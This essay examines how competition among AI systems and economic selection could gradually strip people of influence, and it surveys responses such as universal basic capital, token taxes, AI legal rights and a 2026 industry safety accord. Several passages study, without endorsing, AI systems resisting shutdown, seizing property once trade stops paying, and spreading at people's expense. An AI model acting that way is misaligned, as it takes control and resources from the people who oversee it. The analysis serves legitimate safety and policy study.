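Suppose that two types of actor start out equally rich. Growers reinvest everything and double their wealth each period. Enjoyers spend 1% of their growth on something they value, such as music, so each period they have 1.99 times as much as before. After t periods, the enjoyers' share of all wealth is

1.99^t / (1.99^t + 2^t)

If they spend half their growth instead, 1.5 replaces 1.99.

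| Periods | Enjoyers' share if they spend 1% of growth | Enjoyers' share if they spend half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 48.7% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 47.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 37.7% | Almost nothing |

The enjoyers keep getting richer in absolute terms. After ten periods, those who spend 1% have 974 times their original wealth, and those who spend half have 58 times theirs.

A handicap of 1% takes effect very slowly. The growers would have to double their wealth more than 260 times before the enjoyers' share fell to a fifth. That would multiply the growers' wealth by roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and physical limits would stop this growth long before then.

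Selection is more dangerous if competition continues after growth has ended. Suppose total wealth is fixed, machines wear out, and in each round the enjoyers replace theirs 1% less successfully than the growers. The enjoyers' share then falls from 50% to 1% in 457 rounds, and they also become poorer in absolute terms. This takes four and a half centuries if a round lasts a year, but 15 months for software that its owners replace every day.

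*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes two ways that people who value more than growth could lose. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers but control an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. Bostrom thinks even the second outcome would be a disaster, because those who value only growth would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. But he allows that they could do more good than harm if they increased total wealth so much that everyone else ended up with more.

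### Copied minds

Bostrom's main examples are uploads, which are software copies of human brains that nobody can make yet. In his first scenario, uploads start buying mental skills from specialists. An upload needn't know arithmetic if it can rent a module to do its accounts, and other modules could handle its conversations and eventually its personal decisions. More efficient uploads would outcompete those that insisted on doing everything themselves. The process might end in a wealthy, technically brilliant society with nobody conscious in it to benefit. In his second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work, because love, humour and games no longer help them multiply.

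Bostrom describes these outcomes to weaken the belief that evolution naturally leads somewhere good, not to predict either one. People enjoy art and friendship because of tastes that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and such tastes may not help in a different environment. Human tastes already fit the present environment poorly. For example, hardly any men donate to as many sperm banks as they can, though doing so would give them more children.

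Human biology keeps selection for such behaviour slow. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious community whose women averaged nine children each, but even their children take many years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double within days. Even if colonists spread into space at the speed of light, the resources within reach would grow far more slowly than a population that kept doubling. Unless someone limited copying, average income would fall until few uploads could afford to make another copy.

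The economist Robin Hanson described such an economy in a 1994 essay and later in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). In it, employers copy the few hundred most productive people over and over, which pushes wages down to about the cost of running the software. The copies work most of the time, but Hanson expects them to remain recognisably human, with friendships, jokes and love affairs, because engineers can copy a brain long before they understand it well enough to redesign it.

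Hanson's economy requires only cheap copying of minds and free competition. Bostrom's scenario of the empty society also requires that engineers can split minds into modules, and that the most efficient arrangement of those modules is not conscious. He admits that a mathematics module may work only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case the best design would still be a whole mind of about human complexity. He sees no strong reason to expect this, since the human design may be best only for human brains.

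Play and art might also survive because they are useful as signals. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow one, and dancing or wit may do something similar for people. Bostrom has several doubts about this. Much of this display serves to attract mates, and software can reproduce without them. Display would also be unnecessary if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, much as lenders prefer bank statements to expensive watches. And some signals have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies on the north-west coast of North America, where rival Kwakiutl chiefs proved their wealth by destroying it.

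### Selection among AI agents

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) extends the selection argument from copied brains to ordinary AI agents. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that new individuals resemble the ones they came from, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems could meet all three conditions, because companies release different models, build new ones from what worked in the old ones, and drop those that few people use.

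Hendrycks concludes that the most successful AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread at people's expense, whatever their motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which builds on his paper, gives the example of an AI that helps engineers develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. The AI counts as selfish because people lose some control, even if it did exactly what the engineers asked.

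The speed of selection depends on how much the agents differ. The biologist George Price showed in 1970 how to calculate it. If successors resemble their predecessors exactly, the average value of a trait z changes from one round to the next by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here w is the number of successors an agent leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov(w, z) measures how strongly having more of the trait goes with leaving more successors. If all agents are identical, this covariance is zero and nothing changes.

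Most AI agents in use are copies of a small number of models, so there may be too little variation for selection to have much effect. Bostrom accepts that error-checking could make accidental changes in copied software extremely rare, but he expects new variants to arise anyway as minds learn, gain new abilities and combine in unforeseen ways. Even one unusual agent can be enough. Suppose one agent in a million leaves 100 successors for every 99 left by each of the others. Its descendants make up half the total after about 1,375 rounds. If each of the others leaves 90 instead of 99, it takes about 131 rounds. Low variation therefore delays selection, perhaps for long enough to matter, but it prevents selection only if no fitter variants arise.

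The traits that competition favours also depend on who does the selecting. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile, and customers choose AI they like. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained, some because they missed its warmth, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Selection by customers favours AI that pleases people, which is not always good for them but is very different from disregarding them. This selection gets weaker as AI systems take over decisions about which software to buy and how to design the next model. Hendrycks's conclusion is therefore much more plausible for an economy in which AI systems deal mainly with one another than for the present one.

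### Ideas that no longer need people

Ideas also compete. They spread when people repeat them, and according to Kulveit and colleagues, this dependence on people has limited how much harm ideas can do. An idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect in America, believed in celibacy. They had several thousand members in the mid-19th century, but without children they depended on converts and adopted orphans, and today only two or three Shakers are left. The Hutterites, who regard large families as a blessing, have grown in number.

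AI systems could remove this limit by writing, recommending and discussing ideas themselves. A doctrine that persuaded all its human followers to starve could survive among AI systems. AI can also produce and test new versions of a message far faster than people can learn from experience which ones are harmful.

The old limit was never very strict. Tobacco spread around the world although it kills many of its users, because it usually does so decades after they start. Nationalist movements have survived wars that killed millions of their supporters. The need for human carriers mainly limits ideas that do obvious harm quickly, so removing that limit would matter most for extreme ideas. AI carriers also need computing power, and as long as advertisers and subscribers pay for it, an idea still has to hold human attention, though it can do that without benefiting anyone.

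### Growing first and spending later

The enjoyers in the two-type model could avoid falling behind by copying the growers, reinvesting everything now and spending it once the competition was over. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), makes a more general version of this argument. The term comes from a game theory proof, which shows, for example, that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Similarly, people with the same resources as an AI with bad goals, and equally good AI of their own, could copy whatever it might do to gain influence. They would then keep roughly the share of influence they started with.

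Postponing doesn't require anyone to live badly in the meantime. Like the owners of capital, the enjoyers lose little of their share if the percentage they spend falls quickly as they get richer. If they start with 100 units and spend only one unit each period, their share drops from 50% to 49.7% and then stops falling.

An earlier argument by Christiano goes further. He claims that the next generation will mostly reflect "those who care most strongly about the future", as quoted in *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper that criticises his argument. Selection also works against someone who wants pleasure for himself today, because he spends what someone seeking growth would invest. Patient altruists could do better than him. But the people who care most about the future may be fanatics, and the paper questions whether people with good values would have disproportionate influence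 even without fanatics.

If the competition never ended, those who wanted to enjoy their wealth would never get to spend it. The researcher Carl Shulman considered this problem in a race to settle the universe. If keeping human values slowed a civilisation's spacecraft by one part in a trillion, a faster civilisation in an endless universe would eventually surround it and take nearly everything. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race covers only some billions of light-years. After 10 billion light-years, the slower spacecraft would be less than four light-days behind, and both sides could then use the resources they had.

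This assumes that each side can hold the territory it has settled. Carlsmith has heard people say confidently that defence is easier than attack in space, but he doesn't share their confidence.

Carlsmith also thinks good values could have disadvantages that patience can't remove. His main example is an agent that values growth and consumption for their own sake, which he calls a locust. Suppose burning a whole galaxy as fuel would let an agent reach the next one 1% sooner. Someone who wants galaxies for happy people would hesitate, and so would an AI that wants to fill them with paperclips. Those two could agree to go slowly, because both lose from a wasteful race. A locust has no reason to agree, since it wants to burn galaxies. Carlsmith later regretted the name, because it suggests a pest, and preferred "power maximiser".

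More ordinary disadvantages could matter sooner. An agent that refuses to lie or enslave can't copy the methods of a competitor that does both. People's bodies need protection from poisons and heat that don't harm machines. Parents who want their children to share their values have to spend time teaching them, but an agent that doesn't care what its successors value can use that time for something else.

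Owners can also make mistakes that their AI then carries out. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its owner's errors will do worse than one that pursues its own goals without those errors. Christiano replied that he had in mind AI that serves what its owners would want on reflection, including keeping control of their resources. But he worried that people might give their wealth to an AI with different values because it seems like a good idea at the time. Strategy-stealing therefore helps people keep up only if they use it, and many may prefer to do something else.

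According to Carlsmith, the usual answer to locusts is to prevent anyone from creating them, or to stop them from growing. He finds this frightening too, because a power strong enough to decide which kinds of mind may exist could become a tyranny or end experiment and growth. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this control.

### Whether cooperation would protect people

Competition doesn't always reward selfishness. Suppose two traders earn 3 each per deal if both are honest and 1 each if both cheat, while a cheat earns 5 from an honest partner, who gets nothing. In a single deal, cheating earns more. But if each trader stays honest until the other cheats, and then cheats in every later deal, honesty earns at least as much on average as long as the chance of another deal after each one is at least one half.

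The Nintil reply to Alexander's essay relies on such cases. It argues that most important dealings are repeated, and that people, unlike biological evolution, can foresee traps and write contracts to avoid them. This is a good reason to doubt that competition must eliminate everything except efficiency. Honesty and mild kindness help groups work together, so their benefits may outweigh their disadvantages. But the reply acknowledges that its argument doesn't settle the hard cases of economies of copied minds and hostile superintelligence.

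Repeated dealings also give little protection to people whose cooperation has no value to AI systems. A trader can keep a partner honest by threatening to refuse the next deal, but AI systems that didn't need people would lose nothing if people refused. These systems could become scrupulously honest with one another and still ignore everybody else. Kindness towards people would last only if it put an AI system at very little disadvantage, or if other AI systems preferred to deal with kind partners.

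Bostrom suggests another way weaker agents might survive. In a war among many powers, the efficient agents need not all be on one side, so some agents with humane values could join the winning alliance. If the allies had made permanent, verifiable commitments, the winners could not abandon these partners afterwards. The weaker agents would still need something to offer during the war.

### Whether replacement would be bad

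Some people would not consider the loss of human influence a catastrophe if what replaced people was worth having. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in 1988 and expected them to take over. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should prepare for succession by AI rather than fear it. On this view, each generation already hands the world to one with different values, and people do not consider that a disaster. A peaceful handover to AI might be an improvement if AI systems lived better lives than people do and had moral standing, meaning that their welfare mattered for its own sake.

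Bostrom accepts part of this argument. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. A world of machines would be worthless, in his view, if none of them were conscious. But he rejects the idea that whoever wins a competition deserves to inherit the world. A plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than mammals, but nobody would think its victory was good.

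Human values may not be a reliable standard either. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, say it is far from obvious that AI should follow human preferences, since humanity includes sadists. Evolutionary debunking is the argument that people hold some of their values because these helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not the values are correct. But if a history of selection makes human values suspect, then values that emerge from competition among AI systems should be suspect too.

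Others hold that human values depend on people keeping some influence. Many people value running their own lives, and even a kind and conscious successor can't satisfy that by running their lives for them. People also change their minds about what is good, often after living with the results, and nobody has written down a complete account of what people want. If people had no power to object, an AI that had slightly misunderstood them could keep acting on its mistake indefinitely. The comparison with children is weak, since children grow up with human bodies and needs among the people they will replace, and most of their parents are still alive when they take over. People alive during a handover to AI would also have claims of their own, and a happier successor wouldn't compensate someone who had lost her home.

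Much of the disagreement depends on what makes a mind conscious, which nobody knows. Carlsmith thinks consciousness might come with any mind that can understand itself and its surroundings, in which case even a world of power maximisers would contain a lot of it. He compares such a world to nature, which some people love and others find full of suffering. If consciousness depends on something more specific, efficient minds could lack it and still talk about feelings as people do. A mistake about this could be irreversible once the conscious minds were gone.

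Selection is also a problem for people who welcome AI successors. Even if the first generation of AIs were conscious, kind and fond of music, they would compete with one another, and any that gave up music to grow faster would gain ground. The podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* (Hear This Idea) is about this kind of future, which competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may be a precedent. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them, but farming spread anyway because it fed more people per acre. The farmers' descendants became much better off, but only after thousands of years.

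## Whether people could protect their influence by acting together

If almost everyone dislikes where competition is heading, they might agree on rules to change its course. They could do this through parliaments, courts, unions and treaties, whereas early farmers had no way to make their neighbours agree to keep hunting. But AI may already be making these institutions less dependent on people.

### How one loss could cause another

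Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture to make one another worse. Nothing about the connections between these systems favours people, so whoever gains power in one can use it to gain more in another. One such loop might run as follows:

1. A bank replaces its loan officers with AI, and its profits rise.
2. It spends part of the extra profit on lobbyists, campaign donations and advertising.
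3. Legislators repeal a rule that a person must approve every loan.
4. Other banks replace their loan officers too, which leaves the industry with more money for lobbying.
5. The former loan officers have less to give to unions and campaigns, so the next rule has weaker defenders.

Such a loop can level off. Suppose automation brings in an extra $100 million a year, and lobbying paid for with that money allows further automation worth $50 million, then $25 million, and so on. The total approaches $200 million but never exceeds it. It grows without limit only if each round brings in at least as much as the one before.

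AI companies and investors already spend money on American politics, though not all on the same side. In August 2025, technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a campaign fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stricter ones. Rivalry between companies may therefore weaken the loop between wealth and political power. But both sides profit from AI, and they may agree about replacing workers.

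People can also make matters worse when they use one institution to repair another. Taxing AI to support everyone would make people depend on the state. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar problem with asking the government to protect people from manipulative AI content, because the government would gain power over what they read. They see another with giving voters more direct control over the government, because its decisions would depend more on whatever AI has persuaded voters to believe.

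Kulveit and colleagues use smoking as an example of harmful influence, and its history also shows that people can break this kind of self-reinforcing loop. Despite decades of lobbying by tobacco companies, governments banned most tobacco advertising and raised tobacco taxes, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11%. But the campaign against smoking relied on doctors, juries and legislators, whom the companies could not replace.

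The March 2026 workshop paper *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that people could lose influence because officials already deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers, and that AI systems that select news to hold attention would make this worse. In this account, each crisis uses up money and staff meant for prevention. Experts leave, officials hand more decisions to AI because people seem slow, and the AI keeps applying the values of the year it was built.

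In Sahoo's simulations, people permanently lose the ability to contest AI decisions within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if there are safeguards such as a formal right to challenge those decisions. These figures depend on the assumed rate of skill decay, so they are not a forecast. The paper is more useful as a warning about safeguards that need skilled people to run them, since a right of appeal does little if nobody at the agency can understand the original decision.

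Sahoo proposes budgets for prevention that only a large majority can cut, decisions reserved for people, and barriers between business, politics and culture. One barrier would be a limit on corporate political spending. In the United States, the Supreme Court has protected such spending since 2010, so a limit would require a constitutional amendment, or the court would have to reverse itself.

### Whether people would resist

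Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of politics. In these scenarios, AI keeps improving while society slides towards breakdown, and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička expects strikes, new parties and perhaps revolts, which could slow or redirect the process. A society in serious disorder would also struggle to build chip factories and data centres. This objection is strongest against scenarios that end in collapse, and weaker against those in which people get richer as they lose influence, since they would have less reason to revolt.

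His historical examples are English workers who broke machines, with mixed success. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, but the government sent about 12,000 soldiers and the machines stayed. Farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that many farmers never brought the machines back, perhaps because the machines had been of little benefit to them. Resistance to AI would be harder if employers stood to gain much more from it.

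Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens now are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. But the studios still needed writers, so people would have to resist while they were still hard to replace.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated forces to prevent revolt. They describe disempowerment as global and permanent, whereas Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ. A country that protected human influence could be an example to others, if it could survive competition with them.

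Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect advanced AI. If many people believed a prediction of disempowerment, it might alarm them into acting and so prove false. He doesn't say how likely this is, and he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those already in power.

### Shared ownership of the machines

Kulveit and colleagues expect almost any limit on AI to serve mostly as a stopgap, for two reasons. The more a rule reduces output, the more reason companies have to evade it, and countries that reject the rule may outgrow those that adopt it.

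Sharing the ownership of AI would reduce output less than limiting automation, because companies could still automate. People who lost their wages could still receive income from the assets they own, but how much would depend on which assets those are. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), production needs both physical capital and thinking, and neither can replace the other. Once AI can do all the thinking and companies can copy it freely, chips and robots become the scarce input. Their owners' share of income rises towards 100%, while the shares of human work and AI software fall towards zero.

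A fixed basic income would therefore soon fall behind average income. If it started at 20% of average income and the economy grew by 20% a year, it would be worth about 3% of average income after ten years. Governments could link the payment to capital income, but owners of capital would have a reason to oppose this. According to Growiec and colleagues, no country has adopted a permanent universal basic income.

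They favour universal basic capital, which would give everyone an equal claim on the income from capital. If capital earned all income and output per person were ten times what it is today, a public fund that owned a tenth of all capital could pay each person today's average income. Governments could require large companies to give the fund some of their shares. One proposal bases each company's contribution on its sales within the country, to discourage companies from moving abroad.

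Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these claims. Russia's experience supports this view. In 1992, its government began giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and financiers gained control of the companies.

The nearest thing in current American law is an investment account for children. The government puts in $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track American share prices. At a return of 7% a year, it grows to about $3,400 by age 18, when the owner may start spending it. Some AI executives have supported much larger schemes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wants to tax capital and use the money to distribute ownership to citizens, and Dario Amodei,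 Anthropic's chief executive, who suspects that a basic income would be only a small part of a solution.

Universal capital would give people an income but not necessarily control over companies. If the government voted the fund's shares, it would gain power over companies as well as people's incomes. If citizens voted individually, they would have as little control over AI managers as other small shareholders.

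The scheme would also fail if AI systems came to control most capital for their own ends. Growiec and colleagues observe that it makes no difference to a country's people whether the income goes to foreigners or to AI. Inequality among people might fall, because most would live in the same stagnant human economy beside a booming AI one. Lower inequality would therefore not show that the scheme had worked.

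### Taxing AI use

Taxes on AI could replace the revenue governments lose when people stop earning wages. Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a token tax. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process and generate, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Each government would add a percentage to the bills of customers in its country, so a country with no AI companies or data centres could still tax AI.

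AI companies might report too few tokens, so the cloud companies that run the models would keep their own count. If that failed, the government would charge tax at a standard rate based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, inspectors would examine the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that only inspection would work now, because a model may use tokens for reasoning that outsiders never see, and a company could secretly swap one model for another. A firm that runs a free model on its own chips has no bill to tax, so governments might also need a register of advanced chips.

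Even a perfectly enforced token tax would do little to protect jobs, because Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy as an input. An insurer that replaced a thousand clerks with AI would not pay the tax, though a student with a chatbot subscription would. The exemption avoids discouraging investment, but it also preserves employers' incentive to replace people.

It also limits the revenue. If consumers in the United States spent $200 billion a year on taxable AI services, a 10% tax would raise $20 billion, or about 0.5% of what the federal government collects in income and payroll taxes. Revenue could also shrink over time, because software's share of income eventually vanishes in Growiec and colleagues' model. But the price of a token also covers the cost of chips, so the tax would keep part of its base.

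Powerful countries could also block the tax. Irwin and colleagues mention that the United States has threatened tariffs on countries that tax digital services. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. Irwin and colleagues hope that a large group of countries, such as the European Union, could resist such pressure. If these countries succeeded, their governments would depend on revenue from AI much as rentier states depend on revenue from oil.

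### Technology that keeps people useful

Drago and Laine would rather stop people from becoming irrelevant than compensate them for it. They want engineers to build AI that makes people more productive, and to build it sooner than AI that replaces them. If this worked, employers and governments would still have reasons of their own to invest in people.

They argue that a society's technology helps determine who has power in it. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate a battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power spread more widely. AI that ran well on cheap computers might similarly spread power, while AI that needed enormous data centres would concentrate it.

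But iron weapons needed soldiers to carry them, and AGI by definition can do the whole job alone. Even a useful partnership between people and machines can end, as it did in chess. In 1998, the former world champion Garry Kasparov began promoting games in which people played with computer help. For some years, a good team could beat a computer playing alone, but the programs improved until a human partner added little. Tools that help workers could also speed up their replacement, because a record of how experts correct an AI is good training data for the next one.

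Companies will build AI tools for workers as long as these earn more than AI that replaces workers. After that, someone would have to subsidise the tools or restrict the replacements, and whoever did so would be at a competitive disadvantage. Drago and Laine's approach could still delay people's economic irrelevance, perhaps by many years in work where human judgement remains the scarce input.

People might keep some influence without being economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates, which would represent each person's interests and act fast enough to keep up with other AI. A pensioner's delegate could read every proposed law and warn her about the ones that would hurt her. She would still need a vote, or some other power, to make anyone listen to her delegate, and she would have to trust that it was working for her.

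### Legal rights for AI

Another proposal is to give AI systems legal rights, so that they have a reason to deal with people peacefully. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and powerful AI systems with different goals could each have reason to attack first. People might switch the AI off, and the AI might act to prevent it. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides could expect to gain more from years of trade than from a fight.

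Suppose an AI could seize property worth 100 but expected to lose 40 in the struggle, for a net gain of 60. If trade with people earned it 10 a year, it would gain more from peace if it expected trade to last more than six years. If better machines reduced its gains from trade to 1 a year, it would have to expect more than sixty years of trade. If people had nothing left to offer, trade would give it no reason not to seize the property. The proposal therefore works best while people are still economically useful, and would have to establish lasting habits or institutions in that time.

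Salib and Goldstein have since worked with Arbel to propose "A-corps", companies that AI systems would run but identifiable people would own (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). Each A-corp could hold property and go to court. The law would recognise its contracts and payments only if its digital certificate authorised them. A court could make an A-corp pay damages for harm it caused. Even an AI with no regard for the law would then have a reason to obey it, because the AI would need the company's money and compute for its goals.

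Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to waste their resources and go bankrupt, while those whose AI systems work together towards consistent goals survive. The survivors would respond predictably to fines. But the same process would favour A-corps that are good at gathering and keeping resources, and people would have the most trouble competing with those.

Kulveit and colleagues mention the opposite approach of restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets. This would address the danger that AI gradually accumulates humanity's capital, but an AI could evade such restrictions by paying a person to own things on its behalf.

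### One authority to end the competition

Most of these proposals could fail because someone gains by ignoring them. Alexander's remedy was a single superintelligence strong enough to prevent that, and a world government might try to do the same. With no rivals, such an authority would face no pressure to abandon people and could leave them land, art and free time. But competition between rulers also pushes them to treat people well, and that pressure would disappear too.

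Drago and Laine reject this solution because people would have no recourse if the ruler turned out corrupt or a later transfer of power went wrong. If each transfer had a 2% chance of putting a permanent tyrant in charge, the chance of getting one within 50 transfers would be about 64%. An authority that never changed hands would avoid that risk, but people would have to get everything right at the start.

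Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could keep formal authority after losing all effective influence. A world authority might go on holding elections that no longer affected what it did. A safer version would have narrow powers, such as inspecting data centres or limiting how many AI systems anyone could run, and several countries could each check its work. But much of the competition would remain, and the authority would still need enough force to stop a powerful country from cheating.

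### Slowing down, and what companies have agreed

Countries and companies could also agree to develop AI more slowly without a ruler over all of them. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, slower automation can prevent wages from collapsing, though it eventually reduces output a great deal. A slower pace would also give governments time to set up public funds and workers time to organise. But pausing the training of new models would not stop automation, because firms could still replace staff with the models they already have.

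Drago and Laine doubt that better ways of coordinating will arrive before AI starts replacing workers on a large scale. An agreement covering chips is easier to check than one about software alone, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. The difficulty is getting every important competitor to join.

Several of those competitors called for a slower pace in September 2026. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. These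 statements did not bind the companies to a slower pace, and the essay's three steps would not limit how many workers AI could replace.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains, the companies promised four layers of control:

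- They will monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the models from breaking into computer systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the process and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the document acknowledges that governments might later turn the measures into law.

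None of the four layers deals with wages, taxes, ownership or the use of AI in government. A model could pass every audit and still do an accountant's job for a tenth of her salary, and companies may replace people more readily once they trust the models. The controls also don't include the kind of measurements Kulveit and colleagues recommend, such as the share of major business decisions that AI makes. The accord could help indirectly if audits made AI more loyal to the people whose capital it manages.

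The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they might use those meetings to discuss the pace of development too. But competition law in many countries restricts agreements between rivals to limit production, so the companies would probably need a government's permission to slow down together. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump, who has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, told reporters AI firms should police themselves.
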